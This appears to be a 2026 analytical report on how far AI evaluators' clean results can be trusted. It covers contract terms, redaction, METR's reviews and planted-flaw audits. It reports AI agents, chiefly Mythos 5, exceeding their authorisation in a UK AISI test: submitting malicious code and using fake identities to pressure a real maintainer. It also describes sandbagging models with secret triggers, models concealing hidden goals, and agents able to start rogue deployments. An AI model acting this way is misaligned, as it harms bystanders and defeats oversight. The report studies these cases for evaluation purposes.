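On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models, and in 10 of those runs AI agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

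AISI shut down the runs within an hour of the alert and published its account a week later. AISI blamed some of its own decisions. Staff had given the agents open internet access and had not reconsidered the risk quickly enough as models improved. They had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise live. In some runs, they had set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it had no permitted way to succeed.

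AISI could hardly have kept the whole incident quiet. The malicious code was on a public website, the maintainer had seen it, and GitHub, which hosts the project, had to help clean up. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed similar incidents, which made the admission less embarrassing. The disclosure is therefore only modest evidence that AISI would report a mishap that nobody else could see. Its admission that the task setup was faulty is better evidence, because outsiders would have had trouble discovering the fault.

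The incident also casts some doubt on AISI's earlier clean results. The agents' misconduct started on 25 July, and staff noticed it three days later only because of odd network traffic. Similar behaviour could have gone unnoticed in older tests, so AISI began auditing them. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* puts the records at nearly four million messages.

AISI has since tightened its controls, and Anthropic notes that open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber tests. The change was necessary, but it makes such behavior harder to detect. Mythos 5's willingness to target strangers came to light because it could reach them, and a model in a sealed environment may never get the chance to show the same willingness.

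A follow-up published in October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), replayed the incident in a simulation with no connection to the internet. The researchers edited the model's notes to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually said that doing so would harm a real person. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five of the six other models tested also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would do harm.

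The remaining model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in the replays. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may have come from the model suspecting it was in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the outcome. Testers who volunteer reasons to doubt a favourable result are more believable when they report one without such doubts.

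AISI's investigators worked closely with Anthropic. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, a larger group could read redacted versions, and each organisation published its own analysis. AISI was investigating both its own mistakes and a partner's model. It is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review, which should help, though METR also relies on Anthropic for access.

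### What the network asks evaluators to disclose

AISI, CAISI and the European AI Office belong to an international network with members in ten jurisdictions, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, but it has also dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first guidance for outside evaluators in July.

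*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is of limited use to someone judging a red team. It covers automated tests of what models can do and excludes red teaming and the interpretation of results.

A companion post by the Canadian institute has more to offer. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, recommends openness by default and a minimum set of disclosures:

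- the purpose of the test and the kind of use it is meant to represent
- what the evaluators measured and how
- the exact model or system, with its settings
- the uncertainty in the results and the limits on what they show
- any conflicts of interest, including the evaluator's relationship with the developer

The Canadian institute illustrates uncertainty with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, a result compatible with a true score between 74% and 89%. A finding of nothing should come with a range too, such as the upper limit of 7% for Kimi K3's 41 tasks, but few safety reports include one.

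The Canadian institute also wants evaluators to withhold some material, such as working jailbreaks, questions about weapons, and test questions that developers could train on. It suggests that the public should get enough detail to understand the result, trusted bodies such as other governments should get more sensitive material, and the developer should get what it needs to fix the problems. Evaluators who find nothing could usually publish more, because a list of failed attacks is less useful to a criminal than a list of successful ones. They would still need to leave out attacks that might work against a weaker model.

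The list doesn't expressly include the number of hours the evaluators searched, or the access they requested but didn't get. A report could satisfy all five points and still leave readers unable to estimate d.

The request to disclose conflicts of interest is awkward for governments because their conflicts are seldom payments. To follow it fully, AISI would have to mention its government's agreements with Anthropic whenever it assessed a Claude model, and CAISI would have to state in each report on a Chinese model that part of its job is to promote American AI.

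## Securing the right to publish

Even an evaluator that discloses every conflict of interest needs permission to publish its findings. When a developer gives outside evaluators access, the contract usually determines what they may say afterwards. The terms below are ordered roughly from the one that most weakens a published null result to one that strengthens it.

| Term | What readers may infer from a clean report | What readers may infer from silence |
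|---|---|---|
| The developer can veto publication | The evaluator may have softened it to get it out | Probably bad news, if readers know that a test took place |
| The developer can keep the exercise unmentioned | The companies named did well, but others may have dropped out | Very little, because readers don't know whether there was a test |
| The developer can redact without marking the cuts or giving grounds | The developer may have cut the flaw | A topic the report skips may be one the developer removed |
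| The developer can redact but must mark the cuts and give grounds | The visible text is complete, and readers can judge the grounds | A marked gap could hide something good, bad or dull |
| The developer can delay publication | It may describe a model that customers no longer use | Nothing until the delay runs out, then probably bad news |
| The evaluator can't publish results on unreleased models | It covers released models only | Nothing about the models inside the company |
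| The evaluator can describe limits | If it mentions none, probably nothing important is missing | An evaluator that can't reach a conclusion can explain why |

### What a veto does to a clean report

In the earlier example, 300 of 1,000 systems have a flaw, and red teams find it in 270. If developers veto those 270 reports and allow the rest, readers see 730 clean reports, and 4% of those systems are flawed. Both figures would be the same without vetoes, because blocking a report of a flaw doesn't create a clean report.

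A team that has worked on a report for two months knows that a harsh version may never be published, and may agree to drop a finding to get the report out. If a third of the 270 teams do so, 820 systems get clean reports and 15% of those systems are flawed. The table lists the veto first because a developer that has one can demand cuts, delays or milder wording in return for its consent.

The other 180 systems have no report. Anyone who knew that red teams had tested them could guess why. But suppose outsiders don't know this, and nobody has tested another 1,000 similar systems. Of the 1,180 systems without a report, 480 are flawed, so the lack of a report raises an outsider's estimate that a system is flawed only from 30% to 41%. An evaluator that has to accept a veto should at least insist on announcing the test before it starts.

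### Cuts, delays and warnings

Unmarked redaction can undermine trust in a clean report more than a veto can, because the developer can remove a flaw from the report without the evaluator's agreement. This is harder if the developer must mark each cut and give the reason for it, especially if someone who has seen the full text confirms that every cut is marked.

Developers have a good reason to ask for a delay, since they may need time to fix a flaw before criminals read about it. A fixed delay for every report only makes readers wait, but a developer that can request delays case by case will probably hold unfavorable reports back longer. Given how soon Claude Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5, a 90-day delay can mean that the report describes a model that has already been replaced.

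A right to describe limits doesn't prevent any of these cuts, but it can help readers tell which clean reports to distrust. Suppose developers cut half of the 270 flaws, so that 865 systems have clean reports and 19% of those systems are flawed. Suppose they also cut important but harmless evidence, for ordinary commercial reasons, from a fifth of the reports in which evaluators had found no flaw. If evaluators always say when a cut affected their conclusions, 281 of the clean reports carry a warning and 584 don't. About 50% of the systems with a warning are flawed, against 4% of those without one. But an evaluator that hopes for another invitation may not mention the cuts, and the missing warning would then mislead readers.

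### METR's reviews up to the spring of 2026

METR has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports under several sets of terms. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers a report that Anthropic itself redacted, and Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR compared the full and redacted versions. It considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the cuts were fairly balanced against the public interest, and whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report.

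METR, an outside organization, saw the redacted text and agreed that it could stay private, finding the redactions small, justified on balance and marked in the right places. Of the redacted material, only the details of how Anthropic's models differed in capability and training mattered to METR's assessment. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a general description of what it had shared about those differences.

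That review also shows how much can change before publication. An earlier version listed 23 issues, six of them significant, and the published one listed 12, three of them significant. Anthropic had dealt with many of the earlier issues, and some of the 12 were new. Fixing a report in response to criticism is good, but readers who see only the final version will overestimate the developer's first attempt. METR handled this better in March 2026, when it reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, published both reviews, and told readers to rely on the review of the version it received first.

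An absence of redactions can mislead too, because a developer can leave evidence out of a report instead of redacting it. In its updated review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, METR had no redactions to comment on. But the section relied heavily on private evidence, including internal monitoring and a staff survey that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

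### The option to leave quietly

METR's pilot of February to March 2026 covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its private facts METR could use. METR then wrote a public report that did not need the companies' approval, an improvement on earlier arrangements that required approval for some reports. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits after hearing from them.

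However, until a company approved the use of its private information, it could drop out without any public mention. Outsiders can't tell from the published list of participants whether a fifth company joined and left. This hardly affects what they can conclude about the four that stayed, but it greatly affects their conclusions about the industry. If ten companies joined such an exercise and the three found to have a serious problem left, the public report could truthfully describe seven companies without the problem.

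METR says that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It says this was one reason the pilot had a silent exit option, and that it made METR fairly reluctant to contest redactions. METR mentioned redactions only when it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

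A careful scientist would also drop a claim they couldn't defend, but METR had less reason to be strict about claims that flattered the companies, so the report may lean slightly in their favour. METR still concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust. This second, reassuring conclusion warrants more caution, given what METR says about its judgement calls.

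### An unused veto and a heavy redaction

METR published two further assessments of Anthropic in the autumn, 16 days apart, under very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor edits after its feedback but changed none of their conclusions.

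Readers therefore have the whole review and the reviewers' assurance that Anthropic did not alter its substance, but they can't tell what Anthropic would have done with a harsher review. A vetoed review would not have been published, so readers will tend to hear about a developer's veto only when the developer doesn't use it. The review was also fairly light, as Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal Risk Report, without the employee-like access that Anthropic had announced five days before.

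For the assessment of 5 November, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal metrics and interviews with staff. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to say whether its findings depended on it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and says its descriptions cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

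Redactions prevented readers from checking all the evidence behind METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR's main analysis of benchmark scores suggested a rate about 1.9 times the earlier one. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Most of the METR team nevertheless judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, partly because of evidence that the public can't see. Readers who have only the benchmarks can't rule out a speed-up of just 10%. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

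Many people will have read the conclusion without these qualifications. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, opened by reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

The assessment also contained a null result. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks that would prevent progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them. Finding nothing is alarming in this case, but without that analysis readers can't judge how likely METR was to find a bottleneck if one existed.

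The October review is more useful for checking METR's reasoning, but the November assessment deserves more weight on whether METR found a serious problem, because METR searched much more deeply and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. The November assessment's r was high for the conclusions and low for the evidence. Readers could see everything in the October review but had to hope that a less favorable one would also have been published.

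### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's private access also let it check one of Anthropic's public claims. In its August Risk Report, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

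The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3, and would not have learned that the company thought a factor above two was plausible. The difference matters because METR thinks Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then. A red team can mislead in the same way by reporting "no critical jailbreak" after finding one that fell just short of critical.

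Anthropic could have used its redaction right to hide the discrepancy but did not, which is some evidence that its redactions were not mainly meant to avoid embarrassment.

### What the embedded evaluators may publish

The arrangement Anthropic announced in October lets it require narrow redactions to METR's reports but not veto them. The November assessment shows why readers should look at how a developer uses its rights as well as how it describes them. In that assessment, Anthropic's power over "non-public information" covered most of what METR most wanted to show.

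The evaluators embedded at OpenAI publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce, whose terms are the most detailed, has editorial control over its report. OpenAI sees the report before release and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

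The ban on publishing results about internal-only models could also make Transluce's report too favourable. If OpenAI's tests caught deception in the released models but missed it in an internal one, Transluce would know that the tests had a serious weakness but could publish only the evidence that they worked. Readers should check whether Transluce says in the report that the restrictions affected its conclusions and, if so, give little weight to the good results around that statement.

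The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings. The directors can then ask management about anything missing from the public version, which makes it harder for OpenAI to conceal a problem internally. Outsiders benefit only if the directors then act or speak publicly. The committee's silence could mean that it saw nothing alarming, or that it thinks management is dealing with the matter.

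OpenAI's protocols also cover employee discussions and attestation, which means formally confirming that a statement is true. Evaluators often need attestation because a null result may depend on an engineer's remark that nobody ever switched off a particular monitor. People are probably more careful about the truth when they have to formally confirm an answer, but they may also volunteer less, particularly at a company that has just dismissed METR's main contact. METR tried a version of attestation with Anthropic in 2025. It asked the company to complete a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and later asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers.

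Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. It used that right within three weeks of announcing the pilot. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the exercise. Apollo might therefore be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect it. Other researchers had already said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the programme fell far short of what OpenAI had promised, but Apollo, as a participant, had more to lose by complaining.

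If Apollo eventually reports that it found nothing, readers will know from its complaint to give that result little weight. The complaint also makes Apollo's later reports more believable, because an evaluator that has publicly criticised its host's terms once will probably do so again. If a later report mentions no serious limits on the evaluation, there probably weren't any.

### The case for secrecy

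Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show evaluators far more than the public sees and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, conceded that the November redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that other companies could learn from the details how to go faster.

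People who worry about AI have reason to take that last argument seriously, because if METR had published exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, competitors might have doubled theirs. Developers may also share more when they can redact. Suppose one evaluator insists on publishing everything, gets limited access and finds 40% of flaws. Another accepts redactions, gets deep access, finds 90% of flaws and can publish 60% of what it finds. With the usual 30% prior, the chance of a flaw after a null report is 20% for the first evaluator and 16% for the second.

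Those numbers could easily come out the other way, and the developer decides what counts as sensitive. In 2025 METR publicly agreed with Anthropic's reasons for redacting, but in November 2026, as Brinsa points out, METR recorded the company's reason without endorsing it.

### The case for open evidence

Cotra argues that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on hard scientific questions. She thinks publishing the underlying evidence would expose overly friendly evaluators and let AI companies copy each other's safety methods. Companies find it legally and socially difficult to share details privately, so their researchers learn a lot from rivals' public reports, though these are seldom detailed enough. Outside scientists could also help set safety standards. Cotra notes that a catastrophe would harm them too, but that they would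 gain much less than company staff from moving fast. She accepts that evaluators will have to leave some things out. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, for example, described its methods but not its prompts or code, and she thinks a careful reader can interpret that incident about as well as she can.

Cotra wants competitors to learn from published evidence, while Anthropic redacts evidence to prevent that, but they may be thinking of different evidence. Details of how a company monitors its agents are mostly useful for safety, whereas details of how it trains models faster are mostly useful for competing. METR's November assessment was an unusually hard case because the evidence of danger also showed how to train models faster. Most red-team null results don't raise that problem. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that testers spent 300 hours on a model, or that the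 developer refused them access to its logs, so commercial secrecy is a poor excuse for leaving such facts out.

### Parliament asks for the full report

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for METR's unredacted November report. According to *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report* (Faisal, 2026), the letter gave the company until 4 December to hand over the report or explain each redaction.

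Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, refused to provide either the report or the missing information. White's one general reason for all the redactions was that they removed commercially sensitive information that could accelerate other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR’s work", calling this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

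Byrne (2026), in a letter also titled *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing sensitive material, but argued that Anthropic could still show it privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinise the risks. Byrne added that the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

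White's argument is strong against publication but much weaker against giving the committee a confidential copy, because the committee doesn't build AI models. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, or about other legislatures making the same request. Mowshowitz, who would accept the redactions if they were necessary to get the report at all, has already suggested that Congress subpoena the company.

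If members of Parliament received a confidential copy, the public still could not check METR's evidence, and the members would need expert help to interpret it. But they could say whether the redactions seemed justified, as METR did for Anthropic's report in 2025, and Anthropic would have had no part in choosing the members.

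## Checking that the searchers searched hard

A right to publish lets outsiders learn what a red team found, but a team that searched badly will have little to publish. Outsiders can guess how hard a team searched from who pays it and what it stands to lose. They can learn more by measuring how well it finds flaws.

### Planted flaws

A planted flaw is a flaw someone deliberately puts into a system to see whether searchers find it. An engineer could switch off the filter for one family of poisons, or train a copy of the model to write ransomware whenever a request mentions a certain made-up company. The red team then attacks the system without knowing what the engineer planted. The share of planted flaws it finds estimates d, the detection probability, for flaws of that kind.

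Suppose a team finds 18 of 20 planted flaws. The best single estimate of d is 0.9, but a weaker team might have found as many by luck. If d were 0.72, the team would have had about a 5% chance of finding 18 or more, which makes 0.72 the one-sided 95% lower bound. A cautious reader would use that figure. The last column below shows what a null result from the same team would be worth at that lower bound, assuming a prior of 30% and a developer that reports every find.

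| Planted flaws found | Lower bound on d | Chance of a flaw after a null result |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.39 | 21% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 16% |
| 18 of 20 | 0.72 | 11% |
| 45 of 50 | 0.80 | 8% |
| 20 of 20 | 0.86 | 6% |

A perfect score on five flaws is weaker evidence than 18 out of 20. The calculation also treats each flaw as a separate test of the team. Twenty versions of the same trick would be closer to a single test, because a team that thought of the trick would find them all.

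The lower bound applies to real flaws only if they are about as hard to find as the planted ones. Suppose the planted flaws take 20 hours each to find on average, and a team that spends 46 hours on each finds 90% of them. If a real flaw takes 200 hours on average, the same effort has only a 21% chance of finding it, and finding nothing lowers a 30% prior probability that the flaw exists to 25% instead of 4%. Nobody knows how hard the undiscovered flaws in a model are to find, so whoever plants the flaws has to guess how hard to make them.

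A developer that wants its testers to look good has a reason to plant flaws that are easy to find. An outside body could choose the flaws instead, or the developer could use real ones. For example, it could give a new contractor an old version of its safeguards, in which earlier testers found several jailbreaks, and count how many the contractor rediscovers. Old flaws are more realistic than invented ones, but they are probably still too easy to find, because someone has already found them. The contractor may also have read about them.

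Planting flaws also gives testers a reason to work. In the earlier example of the stopping rule, a tester who would gain $20,000 from a find never starts searching, because a 30% chance of a flaw isn't worth $100 an hour. If an outside body plants a flaw in half of all systems and pays the same for finding it, the chance that there is something to find rises to 65%, and the tester starts. Some of that effort will turn up real flaws. The back-checks on pollution auditors in Gujarat probably worked in a similar way. The team shouldn't know how many flaws were planted, or it may stop once it has found them all.

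The same method could also measure reporting. If an outside body planted 20 flaws, the team found 18, and the developer's draft safety report mentioned nine, then dr for such flaws would be about 0.45. The outside body would have to hide which flaws it had planted from the report's editors until they had finished the draft, and few developers would agree to that today.

### What two teams' overlapping finds reveal

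When two teams both find flaws, outsiders can estimate how many remain without planting any. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are marked. If the first team finds n₁ flaws, the second finds n₂, and m flaws are found by both, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m. For example, if one team finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common, the estimate is 20. The teams have found 16 different flaws between them, so about four remain.

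The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Suppose a system has ten obvious flaws, which both teams always find, and 30 obscure ones, each of which either team has a 10% chance of finding. Each team will find about 13, with about ten in common, and the formula will give a total of about 17 when the true number is 40.

If both teams find nothing, the formula becomes zero times zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Two excellent teams attacking a sound system would produce that result, but so would two teams that barely tried. If the teams found minor jailbreaks but no critical ones, the overlap among the minor ones gives some idea of how thoroughly they covered easy ground, but little idea of how they would do against a critical flaw, which is probably harder to find.

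### Blind audits of models with known secrets

Researchers have started to plant flaws in AI models and ask auditors to find them. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in how its training scored it, and to conceal this objective when asked. Four teams investigated the model without knowing about the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could study the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts, as a customer would.

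One team's loss doesn't prove that access made the difference, since its members may have been less skilled or less lucky. Even if all four teams had the same access, three successes out of four would give a lower bound on d of only about 0.25. More human teams would help, but expert auditors are scarce and can't replay the game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore built AI agents that can replay it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. Their results support the explanation that access mattered, because tools for reading the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to winning.

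A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts at 13% each would succeed about as often, so the extra agents seem to have added less than their number suggests. If the chance of a flaw was 30% before the search, finding nothing would lower it to 27% with one agent and to 20% with the combined system. A different Anthropic agent, which probes a model in hundreds of conversations at once, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to pick them out from many suspicious transcripts.

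Human experts lost a harder game that UK AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in tests unless the input contained a secret trigger. The other three were honest, but two of those had odd habits, such as switching languages in mid-thought, that were meant to mislead the auditors. A second team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

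| Stage | What the auditors could do | Person-hours | Sandbaggers caught | Honest models wrongly suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Read transcripts, try prompts, measure internal signs of deception | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Second | Also train the models | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the first stage, the auditors were over 90% sure that each of the honest models was sandbagging. They concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. Cedar's makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's mistakes, so its wrong answers looked like genuine errors.

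Training access let the auditors catch Cedar, whose scores jumped after they trained it on one correct worked example. But the auditors also became less suspicious of the other sandbagger, Oak, which they had caught before. Oak hid its abilities only on hacking tasks, and the team ran out of time before it could try the same training there. Taylor and colleagues think this training would probably have exposed Oak. The team missed Oak because of the deadline and the order in which it tried things, even though its members had skill, motivation and more access than most outside evaluators get.

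Taylor and colleagues say they can't estimate a detection rate from one team and ten models, five of which came from an easier practice game. But the game does show that the false positive rate matters as well as d. If auditors also suspect most honest models, someone will have to decide which suspicions to dismiss, and may dismiss the correct one.

AuditBench is large enough to show how much the result depends on how the flaw is planted. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour by training models on either documents that described it or conversations that demonstrated it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. An AI agent investigated each model and succeeded if any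 of its ten guesses was right.

Averaged across the tools it could use, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that learned from documents and had the milder concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models that learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training. The 14 behaviours and the time allowed were the same for both groups. Someone who had tested the agent only on the first group would have greatly overestimated its success rate on the second. If the prior probability of a flaw were 30%, a null result would reduce it to 17% if real flaws were like those in the first group, and to 25% if they were like those in the second.

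Giving the agent more tools did not reliably help it find the hidden behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which generated varied openings for the model to continue. A tool meant to make the model more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because the model made false confessions that misled the agent. On the hardest models, nine of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a simpler text-completion tool, the agent never used it.

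The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones far outperform, so its success rates are out of date. The gap between the easy and hard models is more likely to last. It is less clear whether real flaws are easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may leave traces that make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that arose by itself. Taylor and colleagues suspect that their planted sandbagging may have been harder to find than the real kind, because a model that had decided on its own to sandbag might reveal the plan in its written reasoning.

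### Rivals testing each other

Another way to get a serious search is to use a second team that wants to find what the first one missed. A rival developer has the skills and computing power to attack a frontier model, and it gains customers if the model is found to be unsafe. Readers should check its positive findings for exaggeration, but its report of finding nothing is easier to trust because that result goes against its interests.

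OpenAI and Anthropic tried this in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on models that the other had already released, with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, and both published on the same day in August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and found that:

- they were very good at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, slightly better than OpenAI's own o3
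- they resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini
- they refused up to 70% of questions in tests for made-up facts, so they made fewer things up but were less useful
- Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming, while Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering

Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that Anthropic found no serious misalignment in any of the models. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, and gave detailed instructions for making drugs. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic also judged o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned overall as its own models. A company gains nothing commercially by praising a competitor, so these favorable findings are a good sign that both reports were honest.

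They reveal less about how hard each company searched. OpenAI ran its tests largely unchanged. It says its staff had discovered some of the attacks while working on OpenAI's own models and then replayed them against Claude, and it expected Claude to do well on those. A team that wanted to break Claude would have adapted the attacks to Claude's weaknesses. OpenAI warned against sweeping conclusions and said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons. Its staff also used the public interface, so unlike the winning teams in Marks's game, they could not examine the model's training or internal workings.

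Rivals may also go easy on each other. Suppose that publishing a serious flaw wins the tester $5 million of the other company's business and costs the other company $8 million. In a single exercise, each company does best by publishing. If they test each other every year and both have been holding back, the first to publish gains $5 million once. If its rival then starts publishing too, each loses a net $3 million a year, so two years of retaliation would more than cancel the gain. The companies could therefore end up protecting each other without ever agreeing to. In 2025, OpenAI's post discussed what Anthropic had found in OpenAI's models, so OpenAI knew how Anthropic had treated it before publishing. Companies could reduce this risk by filing their reports with a third party before either sees the other's.

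The two companies also share an interest in convincing customers and governments that AI is safe. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, warns that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would raise barriers to smaller competitors without making anyone much safer. Their employees have often trained in the same methods, so they may overlook the same things.

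OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, as The Information first reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, says that the deal would have been legally binding and that each company promised not to keep the other's data. The deal would have covered commercial models but not unreleased ones, so it could not have informed a decision to launch. According to Ehsan, the companies abandoned it for unknown reasons.

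Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles to having rivals test each other's models. A rival that can send a model enough questions can use the answers to train a cheaper imitation. And if a company launches a model after a competitor has warned it in writing, people who sue it later will have the warning as evidence. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* that Elon Musk proposed in July 2026 that leading developers review each other's models before release. Reviews before release would be more useful, but they would also make both obstacles larger.

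### What a null report should state about effort

Most readers can't plant flaws or bring in a rival tester, so they depend on the report's description of the search. A tester or developer can inflate every item in that description.

| What to state | How someone could pad it | What would make that harder |
|---|---|---|
| Hours | Count meetings, set-up and scripts that ran overnight | Separate human hours from machine hours |
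| Skills | List eminent people who looked in for an afternoon | Give each person's hours and past finds |
| Computing | Send thousands of nearly identical prompts | Show whether results were still improving as the budget grew |
| Access | List tools that nobody opened | State what the team requested, received and used |
| Methods tried | Name ten methods and try each for ten minutes, or pick ones the developer already blocks | Give the time spent on each and the reason for stopping |
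| Known flaws recovered | Plant easy flaws, drop hints or leave out bad rounds | Let someone else plant them and record the number beforehand |

The last row is the most valuable because it measures results. The other rows describe what went into the search, and the auditors in the sandbagging game would have done well on all five. They were skilled, spent 160 hours on the first stage alone, had the models' full weights and tried several methods. A reader who saw only those facts would have trusted their verdict on Cedar.

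The item on computing helps readers judge whether a larger budget would have changed the result. If a team's partial successes were still increasing when its budget ran out, it had not exhausted its ideas, and a larger budget might have produced a full success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes this point about tests of what a model can do. It cites a set of simulated cyberattacks by UK AISI, in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The playbook recommends describing such a score as a lower bound on the model's ability. A finding such as "the model could not complete the attack" should therefore come with the budget and a statement of whether a larger one would have helped.

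OpenAI's playbook is the most specific guidance that a developer has published on the subject. It asks evaluators to state:

- the claim they are testing
- the tasks
- the exact system, with its tools and safeguards
- the budget in attempts, tokens, time and money
- the methods they used to draw out the model's best or worst behaviour
- how they checked for distortions, such as a model that refuses, cheats or recognises the test

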